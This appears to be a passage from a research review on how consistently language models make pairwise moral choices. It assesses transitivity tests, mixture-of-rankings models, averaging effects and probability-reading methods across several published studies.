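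Overfitting is unlikely to explain this result. A preference for a letter can't explain it, because the letters drawn for other pairs don't help predict the letters drawn for a hidden pair. The answers must contain some structure that carries over from pair to pair and that one set of scores misses. But the mixture was compared only with single-scale models. A Thurstone model with unequal or correlated noise would also predict that victims who share features are easier to compare, and it might fit just as well.

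Multiple rankings don't account for the SST failures of Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine. The model has one component there, and a single Bradley–Terry component satisfies SST even with coin flips added. Yet Gemma 4's excess deficit is 0.033 and is positive in all eight conditions, so the failures are real by the researchers' own test. The same is true of OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where it has one component and an excess of 0.077, larger than any excess for Gemma 4 or GPT-OSS on any task.

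Several components also don't imply several sets of values. On city populations, four of the seven models had between 2.18 and 4.86 effective components, although there is only one correct order. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek's components, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York, while the largest component places it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from plural values in moral tasks. The distinction depends on the subject of the questions, because the statistics look the same in both cases. Several components in a model's choices about victims could therefore also reflect confusion.

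The data also contain less information about the components than the fitted rankings suggest, because the method uses only the total wins for each pair, not which answers came from the same draw. For example, a judge who follows the order A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half splits every pair 50–50. So does a judge who alternates between B, A, C and C, A, B, or one who flips a coin. The fitted components therefore depend partly on the prior and on the assumption that each component follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the totals combine all eight conditions, a component could also correspond to a particular wording or option order.

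Chawla and colleagues checked the method on artificial data generated from known mixtures of components. With one component, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, the correlation between true and estimated scores was 0.95, and most of the error was in the components with the least weight. It failed when there were many similar components or when coin flips dominated. These checks don't test whether a language model's answers come from such a mixture.

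The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, which is the Thurstone alternative. They also note that nothing outside the choice data confirms the components, and suggest analysing the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

The choice data can also test the mixture of Bradley–Terry choices and coin flips more directly. Both kinds of choice can come from randomly drawn rankings, so the mixture is a special case of the mixture-of-orders model and must satisfy the triangle inequalities. In any triad, the three probabilities going round the circle can't add up to more than 2. The invented rates for the athlete, the executive and the old woman add up to 1.95, so a mixture of rankings could produce them. If the first two rates were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the total would be 2.15, and no mixture of rankings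 could produce them. Fifty victims give 39,200 such inequalities. Applying the Bayes factors that Song and colleagues used for gambles to sets of five victims would help show whether a mixture is possible before anyone interprets its components.

### Other repeated moral choices

No other study appears to have sampled every pair in a long list of moral items many times and tested the results against a noisy ranking. *Who Gets the Kidney?* comes close in its second experiment, which compares every pair among eight kidney patients who differ in age (young or old), drinking (rare or frequent) and whether they have skin cancer in remission. The experiment ran each model on all 28 pairs 30 times at a temperature of 1. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the one who rarely drank. A model that decides by one attribute and breaks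 ties by a second and then a third is following a ranking, so it can't produce a cycle.

Each model's earlier answers stayed in the chat, so the answers within a run are not independent. This dependence could help test the mixture explanation. Each run is a complete tournament of eight patients, with 56 triads. If a model's answers follow one ranking that is fixed at the start of each chat, every run should contain few circular triads, even if the majority verdicts over all 30 runs form a cycle. If a single run is as cyclic as a tournament built by taking each of the 28 pairs from a different run, there is no evidence that the model follows one ranking at a time. But most models' answers may vary too little for this test to be informative. In the first experiment, which repeated 14 other choices 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its own majority, compared with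 17.3% of people's answers.

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, report non-transitive moral judgments in several models, but the figures they give contain no cycle. They wrote 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps, and used language models to label each option with one of six moral values. DeepSeek-V3 favoured care over sanctity in 59% of the dilemmas that set them against each other, sanctity over fairness in 57%, and care over fairness in 52%. These majority verdicts fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness, but the percentages violate SST, with a deficit of 0.07. The majority verdicts of GPT-4o and GLM-4-Air fit the same ranking, with deficits of 0.08 and 0.12.

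Each of these rates is a share of many different dilemmas rather than of repeated answers to one, so it isn't a choice probability either. The dilemmas that set care against sanctity may involve more serious harm than those that set care against fairness. Sanctity is also rare in the data. It labels 1,115 of the 33,020 options, or about 220 for each opposing value if they are spread evenly. A rate of 57% would then have a 95% margin of error of more than 6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gap between it and the rate for care over fairness. The models also received the earlier steps and their own choices as input, so the answers within a dilemma depend on one another.

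The ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues also repeats its questions, but only at temperature 0. Only 20 of its 100 ladders concern human well-being, life and species, or the moral status of AI. Religion and personal freedom scored low, but religion had only one ladder and personal freedom had three, so the differences between subjects are weak evidence that models are less coherent on contested moral questions.

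Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested the consistency of 39 models using menus instead of pairs, without repeats. Each model made 161 choices from menus of 100 alternatives. Each alternative combined answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Seven models were significantly more consistent at the 5% level than random choices from the same menus, when chance alone would produce about two. Passing this test, like having fewer cyclic triads than coin flips would produce, shows only that a model's choices were not random.

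## Tests on probabilities read directly from the model

A researcher who reads choice probabilities directly from a model can check them against a transitivity condition without a statistical test. Wasson and colleagues did this for moral wrongs and found that no ranking fits the answers in 40% of their sets of choices, although fewer than 2% of triads in the same data are cyclic.

### The forerunner: choices between gambles

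The approach grew out of the non-moral experiment by Song and colleagues, which tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, five of them base models and five with extra training as chatbots. Each model compared every pair of gambles within each of five sets of five, in both option orders, with ten random seeds and six ways of writing the odds and prizes. The ten models made 60,000 choices in total.

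Ten of the 11 violations among 600 Bayes factors were of the mixture condition, and one was of weak stochastic transitivity (WST). All 11 came from chatbot versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the gambles were the same in every format.

This good record is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers pooled the two option orders, so a base model that always picked the first gamble would satisfy both conditions. The printed list of ten seeds also contains one number twice. If the researchers used that list, two of the ten answers in each order are duplicates.

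Song and colleagues sampled these answers. Wasson and colleagues credit later work by Song's team with the idea of reading the first token's probabilities instead.

### Seven principles at six levels of severity

Wasson and colleagues took their design from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study of 28 people. The seven moral principles are authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care for others, and emotional care for others. Each of the six severity blocks has one sentence per principle. For physical care, the sentence in the most severe block describes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the one in the mildest block describes a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler.

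Severity is only roughly equal within a block. In the second block, human raters gave cheating on an exam 3.4 on a five-point scale and the general's boycott of American products 2.5. Such differences matter when inferring which principles a model weights most heavily, but they don't affect the transitivity tests, which only check whether the answers about seven sentences are consistent with one another.

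The models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. All ran with reasoning turned off and, where the setting applied, a temperature of 1. Each model answered 21 questions per block in each of two presentation orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model, or 60 sets in all, and the researchers tested each set separately.

Wasson and colleagues applied three standards: WST, the stricter version with a threshold of 0.9, and the mixture condition, which they checked with a computer search over all rankings. They suggest that the standards suit different uses. A model that serves people with different values might reasonably behave like a mixture of rankings, while a model working under a strict protocol should follow one ranking with high certainty.

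The first three columns of figures show how many of each model's 12 sets passed. The last column is a count of the violating triads listed in the paper's extended data.

| Model | WST | 0.9 threshold | Mixture condition | Triads violating WST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 of 420 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 of 420 (1.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 of 420 (2.1%) |
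| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 420 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 of 420 (3.3%) |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

No model passed any standard in all 12 sets. DeepSeek's answers usually fit a ranking, but it never followed one with 90% certainty on every pair. Swapping the two wrongs in every question changed the WST result in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block, and the mixture result in 5. It changed the ranking or the violating triads in 26.

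### One bad triad fails a whole set

A set of seven wrongs contains 35 triads, and the set fails WST if even one of them is a cycle. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained exactly one violating triad. If each triad had a 1.9% chance of violating WST, independently of the others, about 48% of sets would fail. The observed 40% is a little lower because the violations cluster, with five violating triads in the worst set, from Llama 4.

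Other measures from earlier sections also make the models look fairly consistent. The coefficient of consistence (ζ) averages 0.95 over the 60 sets. The minimum feedback arc sets, worked out from the listed triads, total 28 of the 1,260 verdicts (2.2%), and reversing those would make every set fit a ranking. If the verdicts were coin flips, probably none of the 60 sets would fit a ranking.

The failure rate for sets also depends on how many principles the researchers put in each set. With five instead of seven, each set would have ten triads, and the same violations would make at most 19% of sets fail.

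Wasson and colleagues' argument requires the stricter, set-level standard. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means reaching those answers by weighing the values at stake. If a model weighs values by how wrong each violation is, some ranking must represent its choices, and a single cycle rules that out. But a set can fail because of one verdict or because its verdicts follow no order at all, and nearly all the failed sets here are close to a perfect ranking.

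Some principles appear in many more cycles than others. Each principle belongs to 15 of the 35 triads in a set, so an even spread would put each one in about 17 of the 39 cycles. Emotional care appears in 25 and physical care in only 2. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and an item near the top or bottom of a ranking has fewer closely ranked items to form a cycle with.

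The cycle over the interruption, the insult and the boycott appears in both orders for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and in one order for Llama 4. That is five of the triad's ten tests, and it includes both of GPT-5.2's violations. Human raters found the insult worst (3.3), then the interruption (2.8), then the boycott (2.5). Since three models from different companies share this cycle, its cause may lie in the three sentences themselves. An easy way to test this would be to repeat the comparisons with new sentences that have the same content.

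### What averaging does to the results

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the tests again. Four of the five models satisfied both WST and the mixture condition, and all four ranked violating physical care as worst and violating loyalty as least bad. None of Gemini's 12 sets of probabilities had satisfied the mixture condition, but its averaged probabilities did. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact.

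If every set satisfies the mixture condition, their average does too, because averaging the sets' weights on the possible rankings gives another mixture. But sets that fail the condition can easily average to one that passes, and averaging can either create or destroy WST. The table shows P(xy), P(yz) and P(xz) in three invented cases, the last from Wasson and colleagues.

| First set | Second set | Average | What averaging does |
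|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Two sets that fail the mixture condition become one that passes |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.65 | A cycle disappears |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.55, 0.75, 0.45 | Two rankings, x-y-z and y-z-x, become a cycle |

Llama 4 was the exception among the five models. Its averaged choices violated WST in 11 of 35 triads, more than the 8.75 that coin flips would produce on average, although no single set had more than five violations.

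Part of the real data resembles the first row of the table. In 14 combinations of model and block, both presentation orders gave a ranking. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed between 0 and 3 of the 21 verdicts for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but between 17 and 20 for the other three models, nearly reversing their rankings. Averaging two nearly opposite rankings pulls every probability towards one half, and any set of probabilities near one half satisfies the mixture condition.

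It is unclear why three models would do this. A fixed preference for the first or second position is not enough to explain it. If position decided nearly every answer, Llama 4 and Gemini would have given either the same ranking or opposite rankings for the same questions, and in the fifth block they gave neither. Some answers to the swapped questions may have kept their original labels. The averages are evidence against this, because the error would have cancelled most of the moral content, yet Gemini's averaged ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's. The researchers have published the raw token probabilities, so anyone can check. The counts of 36, 8 and 13 sets would be the same either way, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking.

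"Artifact" is also too strong a word for some effects of averaging, because averaging can remove a bias and reveal an existing ranking. Suppose a model ranks three wrongs, x, y and z, on a single scale, with log-odds of 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and 2 for x over z. It also has a bias towards whichever wrong is listed first, which adds 2 to the log-odds of that option. The questions list x before y, y before z, and z before x.

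| Presentation | P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Fails the mixture condition |
| Swapped order | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.98 | Forms a cycle |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.74 | Fits the true ranking x, y, z |

Here the average is closer to the model's moral judgment than either presentation alone. The study's 12-way average can't distinguish this benign case from an illusory one, because it combines two presentation orders with six different sets of sentences. Averaging only the two orders within each block and testing the resulting 30 sets would be more informative.

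The averaged rankings are also closer to the single-set rankings than Wasson and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is exactly the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders, although they report that the averages matched no individual set. DeepSeek's and Grok's averages each differ from one of their single-set rankings by a swap of two neighbours. I would therefore trust the averages as rough summaries of what these models tend to condemn most, but not as evidence that their individual choices follow a ranking.

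### Exact probabilities leave no margin for error

Probabilities read from the model have no sampling error, so Wasson and colleagues could simply check whether each condition held. But under this check, a negligible violation counts as much as a large one. Suppose a model always picks x over y and y over z, and picks x over z 98% of the time. These probabilities fail the mixture condition, because 1 + 1 − 0.98 = 1.02, just above the limit of 1.

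Few people would call that model inconsistent. In two out of three experiments with 20 sampled answers per pair, all 20 answers on x and z would favour x, and the experiment would miss the problem. In the rest, too few answers would favour z for a statistical test to rule out chance.

This seems to have affected the results. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 0.9 threshold failed the mixture condition: one from Llama 4 in the third block, and two from GPT-5.2 in the third and fourth blocks with the wrongs swapped. In those sets the model followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. The 47 failures of the mixture condition thus include some of the most consistent behaviour in the study, and 13 out of 60 is a poor estimate of how many sets were coherent. That figure, like the 0.9 threshold, applies only at a temperature of 1.

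Reporting how far the probabilities are from satisfying the condition would solve most of this. The same computer search can find the smallest change needed. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.98 would each have to move by 0.7 percentage points, while 1, 1 and 0.5 would each have to move by 17. Wasson and colleagues mention a numerical tolerance in their search but don't give its size. A 0.7-point change is small enough for technical noise to matter. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated identical requests to JEV in their non-moral study, its probabilities moved by 1.2 points on average.

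WST has a similar problem. A cycle with three probabilities of 0.51 violates it just as one with three of 0.99 does, and the paper lists the violating triads without their margins. A change as small as a different comma in the prompt might remove a cycle at 0.51. The study used only one wording, so it is unknown how many of the 39 cycles would remain if the prompt were paraphrased.

### First tokens and considered answers

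The first token fairly represents what these models would have answered in the experiment, since the two permitted answers held nearly all the probability. But the same model might give a different judgment if it could explain itself first. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that elaborated before answering reached different conclusions.

Two non-moral findings suggest that reasoning could improve the results. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found that when models used more reasoning tokens, they complied substantially better with a group of axioms including transitivity. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared reasoning and conversational models on risky choices and found that only the conversational ones were sensitive to the order of the options. If the same holds for moral wrongs, turning reasoning off made the models in this study more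 dependent on presentation order than the versions many people use. However, in an earlier non-moral study, reasoning made models' rankings of texts less transitive.

The method can't settle the question by itself, because testing a model that reasons before answering requires sampling its reasoning many times. That brings back the sampling error the method was designed to avoid.

Reading probabilities directly also leaves out any model whose provider hides them. Wasson and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Claude for this reason. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could get the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but no probabilities from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. Access can change between versions, as the later study's use of Gemini 2.5 Flash shows. Still, the five models don't represent current systems well, and the missing ones include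 reasoning models, whose results would be the most useful comparison.

Researchers can test the excluded models by sampling their answers, but this takes many more queries. Reading probabilities took 252 questions per model. Sampling needs 65 answers per question to identify, with 95% reliability, the option a model chooses 60% of the time, so the same design would take 16,380 answers per model.

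### Could several rankings explain these choices?

The mixture of Bradley–Terry models that Chawla and colleagues propose must satisfy the mixture condition, but 47 of the 60 sets here violate it. Taken at face value, this is evidence against their explanation.

A Thurstone model, the main alternative, also produces a complete ranking on every draw, even with unequal or correlated noise, so its choice probabilities are those of a mixture of rankings. If a set fails the mixture condition, no Thurstone model or other mixture of rankings fits it exactly. A single ranking with errors that vary from pair to pair can still fit if WST holds. A preference for the option in one position is an obvious source of such errors.

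The two studies may disagree less than these results suggest, because they tested different things. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over four forms of the prompt and both option orders. Pooling makes the mixture condition easier to meet. In Wasson and colleagues' data, 13 of 60 sets passed before averaging, and four of five models passed after it. When Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt and order separately, they instead tested strong stochastic transitivity and the multiplicative condition, both of which a mixture of rankings can violate. They also judged the mixture by how well it predicted held-out win rates. A mixture can predict well and still miss the exact probabilities by a point or two, which is enough to fail the stricter test.

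The models also differ. Some of those that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before they answer, so chance can lead the same model to a different argument, and perhaps a different ranking, each time. First-token probabilities are set before the model generates any text. They are a fixed function of the prompt, so "drawing a ranking" can only describe their pattern. The mixture explanation is therefore most natural for reasoning models, which the first-token method can't test.

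Some of the open models in Chawla and colleagues' study would allow a direct comparison. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had about two effective components on the Moral Machine choices, and anyone can download it and read its token probabilities. A researcher could take random groups of seven victims, test each of the eight conditions separately, and then test the average across all eight. If the groups came close to meeting the mixture condition only after averaging, the fitted components would probably reflect differences between prompts and option orders, not several moral rankings inside the model.
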